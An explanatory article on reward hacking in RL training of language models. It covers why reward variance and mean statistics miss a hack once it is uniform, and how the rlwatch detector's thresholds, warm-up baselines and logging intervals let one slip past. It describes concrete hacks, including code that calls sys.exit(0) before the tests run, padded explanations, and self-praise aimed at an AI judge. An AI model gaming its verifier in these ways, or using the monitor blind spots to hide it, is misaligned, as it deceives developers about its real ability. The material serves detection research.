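# Reward hacks adopted by the whole policy: why reward statistics miss them and what catches them

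## Reward hacking and the numbers a training run records

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, often to improve its mathematics or programming. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns the reward without doing the task.

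A reward hack may begin in a few responses and then spread. While only some responses use it, their scores tend to differ from the rest. Once nearly all responses use it, the scores become identical, and the run's reward statistics look like those of a model that has learned its task.

### One step of training

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software draws one of them. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response y to the prompt x:

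π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Researchers can therefore treat the model as a *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule of behaviour, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) does. Here the policy is a probability distribution over responses, and training shifts probability from some responses to others.

Policy-gradient algorithms, a common family for this purpose, repeat the following step hundreds or thousands of times:

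1. The training program picks a batch of prompts, for example 64 programming problems.
2. The policy generates several responses to each prompt. Each response is a *rollout*, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a *group*.
3. The *training verifier* gives every rollout a reward.
4. The program converts the rewards into *advantages*, which state how strongly to encourage or discourage each rollout.
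5. An optimizer adjusts the model's parameters accordingly.

The training verifier can be a reward model that imitates human preferences, an AI judge, or a program such as a unit test or a checker of mathematical answers (Wang, Tian and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). The verifier reduces each response to a number, and very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same number.

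The advantage of rollout i is usually its reward minus a baseline, Aᵢ = rᵢ − b, and a simple choice of baseline is the average reward of the group. The update then follows

change in parameters ∝ Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters so that response yᵢ becomes more likely. A positive advantage moves the model in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Advantages near zero, *ExTra* (2026) adds, produce little update.

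If two of the eight rollouts in a group pass and earn 1 while the other six fail and earn 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. If all eight pass, the average is 1, every advantage is 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update except through any penalty terms the developer has added. A group like this, whose rewards are all equal, is a *zero-variance group*. Many algorithms also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards within the group, but a zero-variance group still provides no learning signal from its rewards.

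### When the score and the task come apart

The verifier's score stands in for what the developer wants. The literature calls the score the proxy reward and the thing the developer wants the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the gap between them. Write P(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and T(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

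P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

In a reward hack, moving from policy π to policy π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. One illustration is a household robot whose owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

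Skalse and colleagues proved that, if every possible randomized policy is available, two reward functions meet this condition unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. Almost any imperfect verifier is therefore hackable in theory, but whether a particular run arrives at the bad policy is an empirical question. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) extends the definition to training with a pass/fail verifier, where the sign of hacking is that the verifier's reward rises and the probability of a correct response falls between two points in the run.

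Read strictly, that definition leaves out a case that matters in practice. A model that used to fail a problem and now exploits the verifier has gained proxy reward without losing any true reward, because it had none. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining a hack as a single response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Similarly, a *hack* (or exploit) here means any response pattern that fails the intended task but earns reward from the training verifier. The *hack share*, h, is the fraction of rollouts that use the hack. When h is close to 1, the hack is *uniform*.

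A reward hack can be very simple. In an invented example, a developer is training a model to write a function that merges overlapping calendar bookings. The verifier puts the model's code in a file, adds six tests below it, and runs the file. It gives a reward of 1 if the process finishes with exit code 0, the usual signal that no error occurred. A failed test produces a different exit code and a reward of 0. In one rollout, the model writes an empty function followed by `sys.exit(0)`. The process ends on that line with exit code 0, before any test runs, so the reward is 1.

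Only the calendar in this example is made up. The training environment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) has the same weakness, and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) covers a close variant, a call that kills the test process before any check runs. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), Li, Woo and colleagues found that training could produce similar programs. When they added a reward for fast execution to the reward for correctness, some runs ended in programs that exit immediately and solve nothing.

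If three rollouts in a group of eight merge the bookings correctly, one exits early and four fail, the average reward is 0.5, and the early exit gets the same advantage as the three correct programs, +0.5. Moya and colleagues make the general point that the training objective depends only on how often the verifier accepts, and "makes no distinction between correct responses and hacks". If the exit line is easier to produce reliably than a working function, it can replace the working function. If all eight rollouts come to exit early, they all earn 1, every advantage is 0, and the reward does nothing to move the policy back toward working functions.

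### What a run records

Training software logs a set of numbers at every step, and the people running it mostly watch these as curves. Programs differ in which numbers they log, but the following are common.

| Quantity | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reward mean | Average reward of the N rollouts in a step | r̄ = (1/N) Σ rᵢ |
| Reward variance | Average squared distance of the rewards from their mean; its square root is the standard deviation | (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² |
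| Share of zero-variance groups | Fraction of groups whose rollouts all received the same reward | groups with zero variance ÷ all groups |
| Response length | Average number of tokens in a rollout | total tokens ÷ N |
| Policy entropy | Average uncertainty about the next token | −Σ p(v) log p(v) over all tokens v, averaged over positions |
| KL drift | Distance of the policy from an earlier, frozen copy of the model | average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over rollouts y |
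| Held-out score | Average score on prompts outside the training set | as for the reward mean |

Reward variance depends on which rollouts are included in the calculation. The documentation of one open-source trainer, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, lists the standard deviation over the whole batch and, separately, the fraction of rollouts in groups where every rollout receives the same reward. If the policy always passes half of the prompts and always fails the other half, the batch variance is the highest possible for a pass/fail reward, while the variance within every group is zero. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), written for the training of image-generating models, adds the average standard deviation within groups and notes that this average typically declines before the share of zero-variance groups jumps. *Saturation* is the state at the end of that decline, in which nearly all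 rollouts receive the same reward.

Entropy is zero when the policy gives one next token all the probability, and log 2, or about 0.69, when it splits the probability equally between two tokens. *One Act, Many Masks* (2026) averages entropy over the tokens of sampled responses and uses the result as a measure of the policy's diversity.

KL drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current policy π from a *reference model* π₀, usually a copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning. It is zero if the two assign the same probabilities. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.1, drawing that token adds log 9, about 2.2, to the estimate. Developers can also add KL drift to the loss as a penalty, to keep the policy near its starting point. Hugging Face's trainer sets the weight of this penalty to zero by default and logs the divergence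 only if the weight is not zero, so a run with default settings has no KL curve unless someone adds one.

The term "held-out score" can mislead, because in many runs it means the score that the *training verifier* gives on fresh prompts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a validation reward of this kind and warns that the reward curve tracks optimization of the verifier pipeline and need not reflect progress on the original tasks. Such a score can reveal overfitting to the training prompts but not the early exit, which works on new calendar problems as well as old ones. Detecting the early exit requires a *held-out verifier*, a correctness check that is never used as a training reward.

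A looser arrangement can still help where the training reward gives partial credit. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) plots the training reward at every step beside the rate of fully verified solutions on held-out problems at every fifth step, so a reader can see whether a rising reward reflects more finished proofs or only more partial credit. The held-out sets contain between 58 and 129 problems, so a one-point change in the rate may reflect a single problem.

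### Two runs with the same reward curve

In the calendar task, the average reward can follow the same curve whether the model learns to merge bookings or the early exit spreads until every rollout uses it. In both cases, it can start at 0.3, climb for a hundred training steps and level off just under 1. On both plateaus, the reward variance is close to zero and almost every group is a zero-variance group.

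A second curve on each chart could show the share of rollouts that really do merge the bookings. It would follow the reward curve on the left chart, but on the right it would fall towards zero while the reward stayed high. An ordinary run has no second curve, because a developer with an exact measure of correctness that was easy to compute would normally have used it as the reward.

Researchers have plotted both the proxy reward and the true reward by choosing tasks whose true reward a computer can calculate. In the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, the model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, but it could also rewrite the test file. The proxy reward used in training was the test result plus a small reward for formatting, and the researchers used the true reward only for evaluation. The earlier fine-tuning data for one model contained about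 1.2% cheating examples. During training, its proxy reward rose while its true reward collapsed. By the end, 96.3% of its answers contained a hack when it always chose the likeliest token, and 85.0% did when it sampled.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain the decisions of access rules, small programs that allow or block a request according to ten of its features. The rules cover only 124,416 possible requests, so an exact computation can establish which features decide each one. One flawed verifier checked only whether the features in an explanation were enough to fix the decision. The policy learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features, and late in training one explanation cited eight where three were enough. On held-out rules, the flawed verifier's score reached 0.940, while the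 true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two control runs trained on the exact reward scored 0.838 and 0.905, so anyone comparing the runs by the reward each was trained on would have picked the padded one. The harm recurred in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven, but its size varied too much for the figures to serve as a general estimate.

The same experiments included a verifier that checked only the final word, "allow" or "block". Its reward reached 1.000 almost immediately because the model already got that word right, so 137 of the 150 steps carried no learning signal. The true quality of the explanations ended at 0.714, slightly below where it began. A reward curve that stays flat at its maximum can therefore also mean that the verifier was checking only the easy part of the task.

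The manuals don't help much in choosing between these readings. Hugging Face's manual describes a group with no spread in rewards as one in which "all answers are correct or incorrect", and verl-omni's attributes a persistently high share of such groups to saturation or to tasks of the wrong difficulty. Eight wrong programs that exit before the first test are logged with no spread and an average reward of 1, which a reader would naturally take to mean that all eight are correct.

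## How reward variance rises and then vanishes as an exploit spreads

While a hack is spreading, each batch contains both hacked and honest responses, which raises reward variance. Some monitoring tools use this rise to detect reward hacking. A short calculation shows how large the rise is and when it disappears.

### The variance of a mixed batch

Suppose that a fraction h of the rollouts in a batch use the hack. The rest are honest attempts, some of which succeed and some of which fail. Honest rewards have mean μ₀ and variance s₀², hacked rewards have mean μ₁ and variance s₁², and the gap between the means is d = μ₁ − μ₀. The mean of the whole batch is

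m = (1 − h)μ₀ + hμ₁ = μ₀ + hd

so the honest mean lies hd below m and the hacked mean lies (1 − h)d above it. For any set of numbers, the average squared distance from a given point equals the variance of the set plus the squared distance between its mean and that point. For the honest rewards, the average squared distance from m is therefore s₀² + h²d², and for the hacked rewards it is s₁² + (1 − h)²d². Weighting each by its share of the batch gives the variance of the whole:

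V(h) = (1 − h)(s₀² + h²d²) + h(s₁² + (1 − h)²d²)

V(h) = (1 − h)·s₀² + h·s₁² + h(1 − h)·d²

The second line follows because (1 − h)h² + h(1 − h)² = h(1 − h).

Together, the terms in s₀² and s₁² move steadily from the honest variance to the hacked variance as the hack spreads. The term in d² is zero at h = 0 and h = 1 and reaches its maximum, d²/4, when half of the rollouts use the hack. At h = 1 only s₁² is left, so the variance no longer depends on the gap d, which produced the whole rise.

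### A hack that earns a much higher score

The rise in variance is easiest to see when the reward can take many values, as when an AI judge grades each response. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on training language models to simulate AI agents' environments, describes a hack in which the policy learned to raise the judge's scores by inserting praise of its own output, such as a remark that an operation had completed successfully.

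To put invented numbers on such a case, let honest responses earn 1 on average with a variance of 0.25, and let hacked responses earn 5 with a variance of 0.01. The gap is 4, so

V(h) = 0.25(1 − h) + 0.01h + 16h(1 − h)

With no hacking, the variance is 0.25. It rises to 0.41 when 1% of rollouts use the hack, and to about 4.1 at h = 0.5, more than sixteen times its starting value. It then falls as steeply as it rose. Once the hack share passes 98.5%, the variance is lower than before the hack appeared, and at h = 1 it is 0.01.

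A smaller reward gap d raises the variance much less. If honest and hacked rewards have the same variance s², the peak variance is s² + d²/4. A hack that earns two standard deviations more than an honest response therefore only doubles the variance, and tripling it takes a gap of at least 2.8 standard deviations (d² ≥ 8s²). In a real batch, s₀² also includes the differences between easy and hard prompts, which makes the honest variance larger and the hack harder to notice.

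### Pass/fail rewards

Many verifiers give only 0 or 1, like the test runner in the calendar example. Let p be the share of honest attempts that pass, and let the hack always pass. The overall pass rate is then

m = p + h(1 − p)

Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, every reward equals its own square, so the average of the squared rewards is also m. The variance is the average square minus the squared average:

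V = m − m² = m(1 − m)

Substituting s₀² = p(1 − p), s₁² = 0 and d = 1 − p into the mixture formula gives the same result. The expression peaks at 0.25, when exactly half of the rollouts pass.

| Hack share h | Variance, graded example | Variance, pass/fail, p = 0.3 | Variance, pass/fail, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.210 | 0.048 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.223 | 0.088 |
| 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.233 | 0.124 |
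| 0.25 | 3.19 | 0.249 | 0.205 |
| 0.50 | 4.13 | 0.228 | 0.249 |
| 0.75 | 3.07 | 0.144 | 0.181 |
| 0.90 | 1.47 | 0.065 | 0.086 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

With an honest pass rate of 0.3, the variance starts at 0.21, so the maximum of 0.25 is only 19% higher. An alarm set at three times the starting value would need a variance of 0.63, which pass/fail rewards cannot produce, so it would never go off, however far the hack spread.

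With an honest pass rate of 0.05, the starting variance is 0.0475 and the threshold is three times that, or 0.1425. The variance exceeds the threshold while the hack share is between about 13% and 82%. In general, an alarm set at three times the starting variance of pass/fail rewards can go off only if the honest pass rate starts below about 9%, as in a run on very hard problems.

For pass/fail rewards, the batch variance V adds no information to the average reward m, because V = m(1 − m). In the example, the alarm therefore goes off when the pass rate reaches 17%, whether the additional passes come from working programs or from early exits. A more elaborate statistic of the rewards would not separate the two cases either.

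### rlwatch, a detector built on variance

rlwatch is a small open-source Python library that monitors runs using GRPO and PPO, two common policy-gradient algorithms, and sends an alert when a number looks wrong. It has three checks that bear on reward hacking.

The main one compares the current reward variance with a baseline of what was normal for the run. rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* explains that the program ignores the first 50 steps as a warm-up, computes the baseline from the next 20 and then freezes it. It issues a warning when the variance exceeds three times the baseline and a critical alert when it exceeds six times. In the graded example, the variance is above the warning threshold for hack shares from 3.3% to 95.2%, and above the critical threshold from 8.7% to 89.8%. rlwatch's *Playbook*, a guide to responding to alerts, interprets a spike as a sign that some samples use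 the exploit and others do not, which matches the middle of the variance curve.

The guidance recommends a higher multiplier for sparse 0-or-1 rewards because ordinary variation can look like a fivefold change. For most runs, this moves the threshold in the wrong direction. Variance can rise fivefold only if the pass rate starts below about 5%. In a run that starts at 30%, variance can't reach even the default threshold, so raising the threshold has no effect.

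Another check looks for two clusters in the rewards by applying Hartigan's dip test to up to 200 individual rewards. The test measures how far a sample is from the closest single-peaked distribution, and the check issues a warning if the p-value is below 0.05. It needs no baseline and can in principle detect hacks that the variance check misses. For example, if honest and hacked rewards are equally common and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, two peaks appear once their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart, while the variance triples only at 2.8.

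At a hack share of 1%, 200 rewards include about two hacked ones, too few to form a cluster that the dip test could detect. Pass/fail rewards form two clusters, at 0 and 1, so the test can raise an alarm even in a run without hacking. The test also needs the individual rewards, so if the user supplies only their standard deviation, rlwatch runs the variance check alone. rlwatch's *FAQ* calls the variance check the primary signal and describes the built-in dip test as approximate, though users can install a package with the full algorithm.

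rlwatch has a separate alarm for exploits that spread without a spike in variance. According to *Reward mean drift* in its documentation, the alarm issues a warning when the average reward has moved in the same direction for 50 consecutive steps and changed by more than 0.1 in total. It has no critical level because a steadily rising reward may be ordinary learning, and the detector "can't tell the difference".

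Sampling noise makes this alarm less sensitive than it appears. Suppose the pass rate climbs from 0.3 to 1 over a hundred steps, or 0.7 percentage points per step. With 512 rollouts per step, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about three points between steps while the rate is near the middle of its range. The measured rate therefore often falls, and each fall resets the counter. The alarm suits a curve that is already very smooth or has been smoothed first.

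| Check | Graded example | Pass/fail, honest pass rate 0.3 | Once the hack is uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance above 3 times the baseline | Hack share from 3.3% to 95.2% | Never | No alert |
| Variance above 6 times the baseline | Hack share from 8.7% to 89.8% | Never | No alert |
| Two clusters (dip test) | Middle of the spread, once both clusters are large enough | Can go off with or without a hack | No alert after older rewards have left the buffer |
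| Steady drift of the mean | During the climb, if noise never reverses it | During the climb, if noise never reverses it | No alert |

None of these checks detects a hack once the whole policy has adopted it. The earlier warning is also easy to dismiss. rlwatch alerts once per episode and, by default, does not repeat an alert of the same kind and severity within 100 steps. Someone who opens the dashboard a day later may find one old warning and a variance curve that has returned to normal, as if the problem had resolved itself.

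An additional alarm for unusually *low* variance would not solve the problem, because variance is also low when a policy has mastered its task and can be low when a policy is broken. *Qwen-AgentWorld* links a rapid collapse in its own training to the "Echo Trap", a failure in which reward variance collapses and the policy degenerates.

### How a monitor can miss the peak

A monitor can miss a rise in variance far above the threshold if it measures at the wrong time or compares with the wrong baseline. With the default settings, rlwatch cannot raise the variance alarm in the first 70 steps. This period may be longer, since the documentation also refers to a baseline window of 100 steps.

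A hack that spreads during the baseline steps distorts the baseline. If those steps in the graded example fall in the middle of the spread, when the variance is about 4, the warning threshold becomes 12, which the variance can't reach at any point in the run. If the hack is already uniform by then, the baseline is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.03. A single honest response in a batch of 512 then raises the variance to about 0.04, and the tool reports a possible hack because one response did not use it.

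A rolling baseline, which the monitor keeps recalculating from recent steps, fails differently. rlwatch's *Detectors* warns that it catches sharp spikes but follows slow drift without raising an alarm. rlwatch uses one by default for its alarms on KL drift and on the variance of advantages, but not for reward variance. If the hack share in the graded example grows evenly from 0 to 1 over 2,000 steps, a frozen baseline for reward variance triggers a warning after about 66 steps. A rolling baseline that averages the last 100 steps rises along with the variance, so the current value never reaches even twice the baseline.

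Sparse logging can hide a fast spread. When rlwatch is attached to Hugging Face's trainer, it reads the metrics that the trainer logs, as its tutorial *TRL + GRPO end-to-end (CPU, ~5 minutes)* shows. The trainer logs every 10 steps by default. Suppose the ratio of hacked to honest rollouts doubles at each step (real speeds vary widely between exploits). The variance in the graded example then stays above the warning threshold for only about nine steps. One reading can fall just before that window and the next just after it, when 97% of rollouts already use the hack. If each logged value averages the steps since the previous one, the peak still appears in the log, but it is lower.

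The logging interval has changed over time. In March 2025, Hugging Face listed a default of 500 steps, although the example script in the manual set it to 10. At 500, a run of a few hundred steps could finish before the first regular reading of the variance. rlwatch's FAQ suggests logging less often if the monitor's overhead matters, but it puts that overhead at about 70 microseconds per step, so there is little reason to do so.

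The definition of `reward_std` has also changed. Hugging Face's March 2025 manual defined it as the average standard deviation within groups, while the current manual defines it as the standard deviation over the full batch. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a hack might work on only half of the prompts and appear in every rollout for those prompts. If honest rewards vary as much within each prompt as across the batch, then with the rewards of the graded example, the batch standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 2.0. The average within groups falls from 0.5 to 0.3 because no group contains both kinds of response. Anyone comparing a new run with an archived one needs to know which version of the trainer produced each log.

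### A test on generated images

The calculations above assume a distinct exploit with a known payoff. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the mean reward, its standard deviation and the KL divergence from a reference distribution reveal hacking in a real model, Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, which generates images from text. Four reward models scored the images. CLIP and ICT measure how well an image matches its prompt, while HPS and HP approximate human preferences.

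One comparison used 50 images generated from the same prompt at each of five points in training. Human experts judged that the model began hacking the HPS reward at step 200. In other tests, exploiting HPS produced oversaturated colours, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes.

| Statistic | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean HPS reward | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
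| Mean ICT reward | 0.784 | 0.833 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Standard deviation, ICT | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Standard deviation, CLIP | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| KL divergence, HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| KL divergence, ICT | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

Neither the means nor the standard deviations show anything unusual at step 200. The HPS reward, the one the experts considered hacked, fell slightly, so a check for a suspicious rise would have missed the hack. The standard deviations of the ICT and CLIP rewards mostly shrank, with no peak at any of the five points.

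One possible reason is the training method. Ba and colleagues adjust the image model by calculating how each change would affect the reward models' scores, whereas policy-gradient methods compare the rewards of sampled responses. Their method may push every image a little further towards the flaw at each step, in which case there would be no mixture of hacked and honest images to raise the variance. Measurements 100 steps apart could also have missed a brief peak.

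The KL divergence, by contrast, jumped at step 200 for all four rewards, more than doubling for each, then dropped by step 300 before rising again. Ba and colleagues concluded that KL divergence can signal a collapse but cannot identify which reward caused it, since all four moved together. That limitation matters less in a run with a single verifier. The drop at step 300 is a more general problem, because a check at that point would have found values close to those at step 100 while the hacking continued. The timing is somewhat uncertain, however, because the KL values the paper reports for one prompt at step 300 in a separate comparison are almost identical to those it reports here for step 400.

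That comparison covered three prompts at step 300, again with 50 images each. The mean CLIP reward ranged from 0.142 to 0.296 between prompts, which is more than it changed over 400 steps of training on the single prompt. Ba and colleagues argue that the statistics are too unstable to support a detection rule because each training step draws different prompts. Averaging over a large batch would remove much of this noise, so comparing three individual prompts probably overstates the difficulty.

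The test is small and has no comparison run without hacking, so it cannot show how often any of the three statistics would raise a false alarm. But in this one case, experts could see the hacking in the images while the reward mean and variance gave no usable sign of it. In their own training runs, Ba and colleagues had an AI model inspect generated images every 100 steps. Its judgements agreed with human experts' on 90.5% of 200 test samples, and the inspections added about 0.4% to the cost of training.

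## Which exploits take over the whole policy, and how fast

Variance can reveal a hack only while some rollouts use it and others do not. Some exploits remain in only a portion of rollouts, while others spread to all of them within a few dozen training steps. The outcome depends largely on how many prompts the same exploit works on and how large the training steps are. The model's initial tendency to produce the exploit also matters, but does not determine the outcome by itself.

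### What training would do if it only filtered

In theory, reinforcement learning need not favour a hack over an honest solution. Suppose a developer maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π₀. The best possible policy is then

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

This formula multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. In the calendar task, suppose the reference model writes working code 6% of the time, exits early 2% of the time and fails otherwise. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of a passing response relative to a failing one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The trained policy then passes more than 99.9% of the time. Working code rises from 6% to 75% of all responses and early exits rise from 2% to 25%, so early exits are still a quarter of the passing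 responses.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this known result as a baseline and describe such training as a filter. Filtering alone makes a hack uniform only on prompts that the reference model almost never solves honestly, so it would be enough for a takeover on problems far beyond the model's ability.

The ratio stays fixed only within each prompt. If a developer pools the accepted responses from all prompts, the hacked proportion can rise even under a pure filter. This happens because training raises the pass rate most on hard prompts, where hacks make up more of the passing responses. In the setting that Li and colleagues studied, this effect alone added 5.7 percentage points to the hacked proportion.

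### How prompts affect one another

Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and it departs from the filter even on a single prompt. If two responses earn the same reward and have probabilities π₁ and π₂, plain gradient training changes the logarithm of their ratio at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

where V is the pass rate. The likelier response pulls ahead, and the effect fades as the pass rate approaches 1. In the calendar example, this favours the working code. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical model of GRPO, in which the correct type of solution that starts out likeliest eventually displaces the other correct types. Their argument relies only on equal rewards, so it should also apply to a hack that always passes.

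A larger departure arises because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that makes the early exit more likely on one programming problem also makes it more likely on others. Working programs differ from problem to problem, so reinforcing one does less to make the others more likely.

The direction of this effect follows from a short calculation. Assume that the pass rate is V on every prompt. Where the verifier accepts the hack, the hack earns 1 against an average of V, so its advantage is 1 − V. Where the verifier rejects it, the advantage is −V. Weight each prompt by how often the policy produces the hack there and by how strongly an update on that prompt carries over to the others. If a share u of the total weight lies on accepting prompts, the net push on the hack is proportional to

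u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

With equal weights, u is the fraction of prompts on which the hack works. Li and colleagues call this the hack's *universality*. A hack that works on 60% of prompts becomes more common while the pass rate is 40% and less common once it exceeds 60%. For a hack that works on every prompt, the push is 1 − V, which is never negative.

The formula covers only one of the ways prompts influence each other, and the others together have about as large an effect. Li and colleagues compared a more detailed version of the formula with the exact cross-prompt effect in a small model. The two had the same sign in 93% of the averages over prompts but in only 70% of the cases for individual prompts. The formula can therefore indicate a tendency, but it can't predict a particular run.

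### A test on 64 multiplication problems

To test the role of universality, Li and colleagues trained a transformer with 101,706 parameters on the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9. The model answers with one of the 100 strings from 00 to 99, so they could calculate the probability of every answer at every step instead of estimating it from samples.

For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong string. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, so the verifier's error rate stayed constant. They measured the *hack fraction*, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. Before reinforcement learning, the hack fraction was 0.128 and the model's accuracy was 0.441.

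After 400 steps, the hack fraction averaged 0.025 when each wrong string worked on one problem and 0.160 when a single string worked on all 64. Accuracy was 0.974 and 0.840, respectively. Training suppressed the narrow hacks well below their starting level. The evidence that it amplified the universal hack is weaker at this step size, because the ten runs with that hack ended with hack fractions from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, which is below the starting value.

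Larger steps clearly amplified the hack. The table shows how the hack fraction changed under Adam, a common optimizer, using exact averages over all answers, and under GRPO with groups of eight sampled answers.

| Method and learning rate | Change when each hack works on 1 problem | Change when one hack works on all 64 | Final verifier reward, hack works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
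| Adam, 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |
| GRPO, 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 | 0.996 |
| GRPO, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 | 0.998 |
| GRPO, 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 | 1.000 |

In every row, the universal hack ended higher relative to its starting point than the narrow ones did. Whether it grew at all depended on the learning rate, but the last column doesn't show whether it grew. With Adam, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 both ended at a reward of 1.000, but about 16% of accepted answers were wrong in one case and about 73% in the other. Rewards can therefore saturate without a uniform hack, since they have no variance when every answer is accepted, even if only a minority are hacked.

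To test whether shared parameters cause the effect, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the transformer and trained each copy on that problem alone. The hack fraction rose by 0.0019 for each doubling of universality, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the shared model, it rose by 0.0210. The separate copies' accuracy with the universal hack was still 0.959.

Whether a hack takes over also depends on which problems the model already makes the mistake on. In the main experiment, earlier training had taught the model to produce each wrong string mostly on the problems where the verifier would accept it. In another version, the model produced the string about equally often on every problem. Training then suppressed the hack at every universality below 1, meaning unless it worked on all 64 problems, because each problem where the verifier rejected the string made the model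 less likely to produce it.

A verifier's overall error rate poorly predicts these outcomes. When Li and colleagues varied both universality and the error rate eightfold, universality accounted for 43% of the variation in the odds of a hacked answer, and the error rate accounted for 12%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that different patterns of verifier error could delay learning, halt it early or make it collapse, and that the overall error rate did not predict which would happen.

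Li and colleagues also compared two repairs, each of which removed 64 accepted wrong answers. The first removed one string that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the second removed 64 strings that it accepted on one problem each. At the larger of two learning rates, the first repair led to accuracy 38 percentage points higher than the second did. The verifier's reward stayed at 0.973 or above after both repairs, so a developer watching only the reward would not have seen the difference.

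### Exploits in language models

Two experiments on language models fit the distinction between narrow and universal hacks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 Python problems. Each problem had about three tests, and some wrong programs passed them. These errors are narrow, because a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is usually useless on another.

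In the main model, the share of rewarded programs that failed a much larger set of tests stayed nearly flat over 400 GRPO steps, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. The share was also flat in a second model and declined in a third. A manual audit attributed about half of the main model's failures to wrong code and the rest to causes such as defective extra tests. Zhang used no KL penalty, so that does not explain the flat curve. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, which suggests that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones.

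By contrast, the test-file exploit in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments works on every problem. After the contaminated fine-tuning, the model that ended above 96% learned the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues suggest that universality explains the difference from Zhang's result, but nobody has measured it in either setting.

A universal exploit does not always take over the policy, however. Without the contaminated fine-tuning, only two of eight models in the study by Khalifa and colleagues learned to hack, and one of them levelled off at a hacking rate of about 60%. Even after the fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's rate stayed near zero. The researchers also fine-tuned smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. One model reached a hacking rate of about 80% in all three cases, but took longer when fewer of the examples showed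 cheating. Another levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples showed cheating, and at roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% did.

### How many steps the spread takes

The model of GRPO by Rad and colleagues also describes how fast a rewarded type of response spreads on a single prompt. Applied to a hack that always passes while all other responses fail, it gives

dh/dt = η · h^(3/2) · (1 − h)^(3/2)

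where η sets the overall speed. The hack share grows fastest at one half and very slowly near 0 and 1. If the climb from 10% to 90% takes 20 steps, the climb from 0.1% to 10% takes about 108 steps, and the last stretch from 90% to 99% takes another 27. The hack therefore spends most of its history too rare to change the variance much. A response with a probability of exactly zero never spreads, because training can only reinforce what the policy samples.

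*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post by Prime Intellect, a company that hosts training runs, reports measured takeover times. The company trained a model with 1 billion parameters on short writing tasks and added a hidden reward for using a particular word. A program can check for the word, so the hack share is known exactly. In one set of runs, the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run had a different hidden word.

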